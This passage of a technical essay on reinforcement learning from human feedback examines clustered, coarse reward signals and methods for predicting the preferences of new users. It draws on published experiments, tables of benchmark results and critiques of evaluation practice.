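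This gave 24 comparisons between clustered and continuous rewards. Clustering did better by more than the margin of error (one standard deviation on each side) in 10, and the other 14 were within it. If clustering had no effect, it would do better by more than this margin in about one of the 24 on average, so chance is unlikely to explain ten. However, the comparisons are not independent, because each trained system took all three tests.

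The table shows the average scores on MATH, with the standard deviation between runs. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, continuous | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, continuous | β = 0.05, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
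| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering produced the largest gains where training on continuous scores made the model worse. Training on ArmoRM's continuous scores cut the model's performance by more than half. Clustering prevented most of that loss, but the model still performed worse than before training. With the Skywork V1 scores, which already worked well, clustering added at most 1.6 points.

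With clustering, the Skywork V2 result at the stronger penalty fell from 51.6 to 33.4. The developers count this as within the margin of error because the runs varied so much. Two runs at about 50 and one near zero would produce these figures, and the developers do report that one run broke down and answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. They note that training on continuous scores can fail in the same way. Here, one of three clustered runs failed and apparently none of the three continuous ones did, but that is too few runs to show whether clustering raises the risk. The claim that clustering never made results worse therefore depends on treating the failed run as noise.

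All these results come from one small language model and one training algorithm. The three benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so utility on them is close to the two levels the theory assumes. Half of the training prompts were ordinary conversations, but no test measured whether the system's conversation became better or worse.

*Echo-N1* (2025), an earlier project on empathetic dialogue, partly fills this gap. Its reward model estimated the probability that the system's response was better than a reference answer. With discrete rewards, the system performed better than when it was trained directly on this probability, and it took longer to start exploiting the reward. The researchers suggest that discrete rewards are closer to what people do when they judge which of two answers is better. The result shows that coarse rewards can also help where no program can check the answer,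 though the project did not test clustering.

### Distinctions that matter to some users

Averaging can create ties that match nobody's preference, as with the diners who disagreed about meat. A partition based on the average person could therefore put a brief answer and a detailed one in the same cell, even if every user clearly preferred one or the other.

*Artificial Hivemind* supports averaging in such cases. It finds that annotators often prefer different answers even when the average ratings are similar, and interprets this as a sign that several answers can be equally good. But much of the disagreement reflects what people want rather than mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces some disagreements between annotators to annotation errors, but others to unclear tasks, response style and refusals.

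If one system has to serve everybody, merging the two answers is still better than using the usual continuous reward model, which would score one of them slightly higher, perhaps for no good reason. Training could then nearly eliminate the other. With equal rewards, both answers stay about as common as they were in the starting model. But a shared partition contains no information about who prefers which answer, so a developer who wants to give each user the one they prefer needs per-user partitions, or at least separate ones for groups with different tastes.

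### Slower learning

Coarse rewards may also slow training, because giving different answers the same score removes some of the variation in scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training improves a system's answers only slowly if the reward model gives them very similar scores, however accurate those scores are.

GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation in each group, but it cannot do so when all the answers in a group have the same reward, since every advantage is then zero. Suppose a prompt has one cell for right answers and one for wrong answers, and the system writes eight answers. If it is right 90% of the time, all eight are right in 43% of groups, and the system learns nothing from those groups. This matters little if right answers really are equally good. If it is right only 1% of the time, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups,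 which is a more serious loss because a continuous score might have shown which wrong answer came closest.

Reward clustering could slow learning and so lower the best performance a system can reach. Its developers acknowledge this, but report that in their experiments, training on clustered rewards kept the benefits of the original reward models while limiting the harm. The results on MATH mostly support this, but the starting model could already solve nearly half of those problems. A test on much harder problems, where most groups contain only wrong answers, would be more demanding. Clustering also makes training take about 15% longer for the same number of prompts.

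### Other remedies

Some rival methods keep continuous scores but give unreliable ones less influence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that one confusing answer with an extreme score can distort its group's average, making good answers look worse than average. The method estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each answer and adjusts the advantages accordingly. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each answer in two ways and uses both results to estimate how reliable its score is. In a test on medical reasoning, this reduced overclaiming and improved answer quality, as rated by an independent judge.

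These methods address a different error than a coarse utility does. A reward model may score an answer with a goblin 0.1 higher than one without, and do so with little uncertainty. Weighting by reliability would keep that difference, while clustering with a large enough Δ would remove it. But clustering does little about a bad answer that receives a very high score, because the answer forms a top cluster of its own.

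Developers can also build the levels into the reward model. The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues learns thresholds from graded comparisons, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to output a probability for each of several quality levels. Both require training a new reward model, whereas clustering works with an existing one, but levels learned from human labels more directly reflect what people consider equally good.

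Zhang, Yu and colleagues leave training unchanged and ask the finished system for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. The method can restore variety that training suppressed, but a user who asks for a single answer still gets the one the reward model favoured.

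## Applying the model to users not seen in training

A deployed system serves many people who contributed no ratings or comparisons to its training data. A per-user partition cannot predict how these new users will judge the options, because each of its cells belongs to a particular training user. A population-level partition can provide predictions, but only if we assume that new users divide the options as the training users did.

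### How predictions for a newcomer fail

In the A-to-F example, the ratings of the lenient, middle and strict users put the six items in the order AB, C, DE, F. A learner that applies this order to a new user can make several kinds of error.

The newcomer's threshold may be unknown, so the learner can't predict whether they would approve C. This matters little if the newcomer shares the order, because anyone who approves at least one item approves F, and F is still the best recommendation.

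A newcomer who orders the cells differently is a more serious problem. If the newcomer has the opposite taste and approves only A, the learner will start by recommending the item they like least. Searching for their threshold won't help, since no threshold on the shared scale gives A a thumbs up and F a thumbs down.

A new user may also perceive a difference between items that every training user rated the same. Item D is worth 0.55 and item E is worth 0.7, so a new user with a threshold of 0.6 rejects D and approves E. The training thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 put both items in the same cell, so the learner can only choose between them at random.

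How often this happens depends on the number of training users. If scores and thresholds come from the same distribution, the chance that a newcomer's threshold separates two of n items that m training users left tied is

n(n − 1) / ((n + m)(n + m + 1))

For 100 items, the risk is 25% with 100 training users and 0.8% with 1,000. It is higher for new users from a group missing from the training data, such as professional tasters on a platform whose training users were casual diners.

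### With no data from the newcomer

Villemaud and colleagues note that users who have not rated anything are indistinguishable. Predictions for a new user therefore naturally start from the distribution of thresholds in the population. If the new user comes from the same population as the training users, the probability that they will approve an item is the share of training users who approve it.

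Suppose 55% of a large group of users approve D and 70% approve E. The best guess is that a new user approves both, which is wrong 45% of the time for D and 30% of the time for E. In general, if a share q of users approve an item, the best guess is wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. If approval rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is 25%.

When everyone shares the same order, the 15% of users who approve E but not D have thresholds between the two. The new user therefore has an 85% chance of putting D and E in the same cell, which is a tie.

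These estimates are unreliable when there are few training users. In the A-to-F example, a fourth user might separate D from E, even though the estimates suggest that nobody does because the same two of the three training users approve both. If the fourth user comes from the same population, their threshold is equally likely to fall into any of the four gaps around the three known thresholds. It therefore has a 25% chance of lying between 0.5 and 0.8, and a chance of up to 25% of separating D from E.

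Disagreement about which answer is better limits predictions further. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that gives everyone the same answer disappoints at least 49% of them. If each person's preference is firm, a system that knows who is asking could satisfy everyone.

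Background information about a new user can help predict their preferences. Researchers often fit a hierarchical Bayes model, which estimates how preferences vary across surveyed users and may relate them to characteristics such as income. For cases where no survey exists, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used a language model to estimate a person's trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They converted these estimates into a starting estimate of the person's utility function and updated it as the person made choices.

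Across seven datasets, starting from a language model's estimate instead of an uninformed one raised accuracy before the first observed choice by 5 to 40 percentage points. The estimate improved log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, about as much as surveying 6 to 40 users, but on all datasets but one it improved accuracy only as much as surveying about six users at most. Leaving out the person's characteristics made little difference on most datasets, so the language model mainly contributed knowledge of what people in general want. Its estimates were also overconfident, and their ranges had to be made about 16 times wider to be useful.

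### With a few ratings

If a new user ranks the cells in the same order as the training users, a few well-chosen ratings can locate their threshold. Suppose there are ten cells, numbered from worst to best, and the new user's threshold lies between cells 8 and 9. The learner shows the user one item at a time, and the user gives it a thumbs up or thumbs down.

1. The newcomer rejects an item from cell 5, so the threshold is in cells 5 to 10.
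2. They reject an item from cell 7, which leaves cells 7 to 10.
3. They reject an item from cell 8, which leaves cells 8 to 10.
4. They approve an item from cell 9, which leaves cells 8 and 9.

The learner can now predict a thumbs down for cells 1 to 7 and a thumbs up for cell 10. Each rating roughly halves the uncertain range, so K cells take about log₂(K − 1) ratings, rounded up, which is four for ten cells and seven for a hundred. If values and thresholds are spread evenly, four ratings of randomly chosen items leave a third of the scale uncertain on average, compared with a sixteenth when each item is chosen to halve the range.

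The search relies on every answer. If each is wrong 10% of the time, all four are right in 66% of searches. Asking about three items from each chosen cell and taking the majority answer raises this to 89%, assuming mistakes are independent. However, it takes 12 ratings instead of four. In an ordered logit, most mistakes occur near the threshold, where they matter less, so the real loss may be smaller.

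A newcomer who ranks the cells in a different order is harder to deal with, because the search cannot detect the mismatch. Suppose someone with the opposite taste likes only cells 1 to 3. They reject the items from cells 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the learner infers that they are very strict and might like something from cell 10, which is their least favourite. The four answers are consistent with the model, because every possible set of answers fits some threshold. The learner should ask for an extra rating or two at the extremes. A thumbs up for cell 1 and a thumbs down for cell 10 would show that the shared order does not fit this person.

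To find out whether a newcomer perceives finer differences, the learner has to ask about several items in the same cell. The newcomer with a threshold of 0.6 would reject D and approve E, so the learner could also rank E above D for later users. The learner cannot tell from such ratings whether a newcomer is severe or dissatisfied.

When users' tastes differ in several respects, the learner must choose items that reveal each one. *Combating the Cold Start User Problem in Model Based Collaborative Filtering* (Biswas, Lakshmanan and Basu Ray, 2016) analyses recommender systems that describe each item by a few features and each user by weights on those features. The predicted rating is the weighted sum of the item's features. The best items to ask a new user about are those that minimise the total variance of that user's estimated weights.

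Suppose the features are action and humour, and each rating has a noise variance of 1. If a new user rates a pure action film, with features (1, 0), and a pure comedy, with features (0, 1), each rating measures one weight, and the variances of the two estimated weights add up to 2. If they instead rate two action films, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the estimated weight on humour is ten times the difference between the ratings. Its variance is 100 × 2 = 200, and the total is 201.

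Biswas and colleagues prove that finding the best set of items is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and they use approximations instead. Their formula treats ratings as precise numbers plus noise. But someone with coarse cells would probably give the two action films the same rating, and the learner would wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about humour.

A system can also adapt its questions to a new user's earlier answers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks each new user informative questions and predicts the preferences it did not ask about. Its predictions matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, which needed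 at least 2.5 times as many interactions.

### With some comparisons

Comparisons let a learner use the same idea without naming the features in advance. Barreto and colleagues train a reward model to find features that explain why raters disagree. User h's utility for response y is

u_h(y) = w_h1 × φ₁(y) + w_h2 × φ₂(y) + …

where the features φ are the same for everyone and the weights w_h belong to the user. For a newcomer, the learner keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using the Bradley-Terry model. Because there are few weights, this takes few comparisons.

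The features must suit people outside the training data, so the number of raters matters as well as the number of comparisons. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. For any given model, Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between its average loss on the training data and its average loss across the population. If the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

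(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here g is ln(2/δ), W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance between raters' average losses. More comparisons per rater reduce only the term with W. The table shows the bound for 95% confidence, with W at 0.04 and B at 0.01 for illustration.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
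|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

One comparison from each of a thousand people gives a tighter bound than unlimited comparisons from a hundred people. But one comparison per rater may be too few in practice, because a single answer gives little information about that rater's weights, which are needed to find the features.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model had to learn the relevant features itself. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other preferences. Two large language models given the same ten examples in their prompts did no better than chance. Another test used existing reward models as users, treating each in turn as the new user. With 50 comparisons,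 the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of K prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from the training users. The learner needs to estimate only how much weight a newcomer gives to each prototype. For a simplified version of the model, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the extra loss on newcomers by

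√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the number of dimensions that describe a response, N is the number of training users, and m is now the number of comparisons from the newcomer. More training users improve the prototypes but don't affect the second term. Four times as many comparisons from the newcomer halve it.

With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 55.4% for a model without personal weights. But this test was easy because the labels depended only on length. One group of simulated users preferred longer summaries and the other shorter ones, so a single comparison between a long and a short summary would show which group a new user belonged to.

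PAL also fails for newcomers who are not a mixture of the prototypes. Suppose one prototype's ideal summary is 100 words long and the other's is 300. A mixture can represent someone whose ideal is 200 words, but not someone whose ideal is 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive.

A newcomer's weights are uncertain after only a few comparisons. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user by a probability distribution and combine several shared reward functions. When the functions relevant to a user disagree about a pair, the model becomes less confident. It predicts a preference with probability

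σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

where σ is the logistic function, and μ and s² are the weighted mean and variance of the score differences. Suppose two reward functions have equal weight, and one favours A by 3 while the other favours B by 1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the model gives A a 65% chance of being preferred, instead of the 73% that the mean alone would imply.

On the most diverse simulated population, this method predicted 95.1% of newcomers' preferences, compared with 90.5% for a single Bradley-Terry reward model. The gain was much smaller with real people. On PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses, the method predicted 61.6% of preferences for 623 newcomers and the single model predicted 60.2%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9 points between runs. A separate test of model size updated only a small set of added parameters instead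 of the whole language model, and the method's accuracy there was 60.6%, so the gain may depend on details of training.

### What these methods assume about coarseness

Reward features, PAL and variational reward factorisation all assume continuous utilities. They can adapt to a new user who ranks options differently, but without thresholds or cells, they cannot represent which options that user considers equally good.

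A partial exception is to group users into a few clusters, each with its own reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, 2026) learn the clusters from labels of "good" or "bad" on single stretches of a robot's behaviour. They model the probability of "good" as the logistic function of the score, that is, as an ordered logit with one threshold at zero. Everyone in a cluster shares that threshold, so a strict user and a lenient one with the same taste may end up in different clusters.

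The same calculation could assign a new user to a cluster. Suppose the user labels three stretches of behaviour. The first cluster's model gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second's gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so if both clusters are equally common, the user has an 85% probability of belonging to the first. Kim and colleagues favour a small number of clusters partly because a manufacturer can check a few versions of a robot's behaviour for safety, but not a separate one for every user. They tested the method on simulated robots.

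One could also combine the approaches by predicting a newcomer's preference order from features and estimating their thresholds with an ordered logit that starts from the population's distribution. None of these papers tests such a model on newcomers.

### Evidence against personal terms

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) suggests that modelling individual differences may add nothing for real people. It splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Setting all the personal parts to zero shows how much they contribute.

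The model's personal parts did not measurably improve its predictions. On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses, removing them changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Including them did not help even for users with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than another user's did.

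They also learned a shared model from 140 users in the Community Alignment dataset and adapted it to 60 others. The table shows this test alongside the earlier ones. The datasets and models differ between rows, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Method | Newcomers | Comparisons from each | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Simulated, judging by length | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
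| Variational reward factorisation | Simulated from ten reward models | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 20 people judging summaries | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 623 people in PRISM | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Reward basis decomposition | 60 people in Community Alignment | 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| Reward basis decomposition | 60 people in Community Alignment | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

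Gains are large only for simulated users whose differences were built in by researchers. For real people, the effect ranges from a loss of about one point to a gain of two. The shared part of the model did carry over to new people, predicting the choices of the 60 newcomers 2.9 points better than the original reward model.

The null result could be because users agree about most of these responses. The remaining errors would then be mostly noise or guesses between near-ties, which no model can predict. In the earlier study, people repeated 68% of their choices between chatbot responses, which gives a rough idea of the limit. If a person's two answers about each pair were independent, even a perfect model of that person would predict only between 68% and 80% of such answers. It would predict 68% if people were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest, and 80% if they were equally consistent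 on every pair. That study was small and used a different dataset, but it suggests that a shared model with 67% accuracy may have little room to improve.

The data may also hide real differences between users. Chen and colleagues point out that strict instructions make preference datasets more uniform, because raters apply the instructions rather than their own taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead builds its test pairs around individual users' stated needs. It reports that reward models still choose the right response in 70% to 75% of cases without seeing a user's profile, because many personal needs overlap with general standards such as clarity. It attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences, but some of the gap could be ordinary mistakes that the reward models would make even with the profiles.

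The method could also be at fault, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it by planting preferences in the data. In a simulated population that disagreed on 37% of pairs, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. When they added two opposing preferences to PRISM's real response pairs, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per user. The method can therefore detect strong differences between users with the amount of data available.

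However, they planted the preferences directly in the model's numerical representation of the responses. A real difference in taste might be weaker, or might depend on something this representation leaves out. The representation came from a reward model trained without distinguishing between users, and the researchers did not update it. Barreto and colleagues found that adding personal weights to features learned this way did not improve results, while learning the features with raters kept separate did. The small gain on PRISM that Lee and colleagues report came from a model that updated its representation during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

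For a coarse utility, these findings are evidence against separate orders for each user in these datasets, but they leave open whether separate thresholds would improve predictions of ratings. The tests use only which of two responses each person preferred. If people share an order and differ only in their thresholds on value, one shared utility predicts all their comparisons equally well and personal terms add nothing, even though their ratings could differ greatly.

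### Holding out whole users

Barreto and colleagues distinguish between generalising to new responses for known users and generalising to new users. Holding out only some of each user's answers tests the first, because the model has already learned that user's weights or thresholds from the rest.

A method can do better than a shared model on known users but worse on new ones. On the simulated users of Lee and colleagues, an earlier method called PReF predicted 94.4% of known users' preferences, four points more than a shared model. It predicted 81.1% of new users' preferences, nine points less than the shared model. In the test with Reddit summaries, a personalised form of direct preference optimization fell from 91% for known users to 55% for new ones.

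A proper test splits the people into two groups before training. The learner trains on one group, then receives a few answers from each person in the other and predicts the rest. Arcanjo and colleagues held out 100 people per dataset and revealed their choices one at a time, which shows how accurately each method predicts at first and how quickly it improves.

The number of people held out limits how precisely a test can measure the average benefit of a personal model, however many answers each person gives. Lee and colleagues' test on summaries had about 1,150 test comparisons per newcomer but only 20 newcomers. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average is at least 5/√20 = 1.1 points, more than half of the two-point gain they found.

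The choice of users can also affect the results. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) drops PRISM users with fewer than six conversations before dividing users equally into seen and unseen groups. On Reddit, it keeps only 40 annotators, who average about 3,750 comparisons each. Researchers need enough answers from each person to score their predictions, but people who answer thousands of questions may judge differently from a typical newcomer who answers three.

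Texts must not overlap between training and testing, because a model could otherwise memorise which responses usually win. Eldagla and colleagues therefore hold out whole prompts, along with every response to them, in their simulated test. They also found a formatting error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from its punctuation. Correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model.

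Useful baselines for a new user's personal model include a well-trained shared model and another user's personal model. If the other user's weights predict the new user's choices as well as the new user's own weights do, the personal model has not learned anything specific to the new user.

Testing a coarse utility also requires keeping the ties, which current evaluations mostly discard. Lee and colleagues build each PRISM pair from a person's highest- and lowest-rated responses. *PEARL* (2026) uses only PRISM interactions with four responses and a gap of more than 0.3 between ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves 18.5% of the data. It reports similar results with minimum gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, but these also exclude the closest ratings.

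Suppose a new user considers the two options equally good in 30% of pairs. A model that never predicts a tie can be right about at most 70% of all pairs, yet it could score 100% on a test that leaves out ties. Researchers could instead let new users answer "about the same", use a few of each person's answers to set the model's tolerance, and report discriminative ability and specificity separately on the remaining answers.
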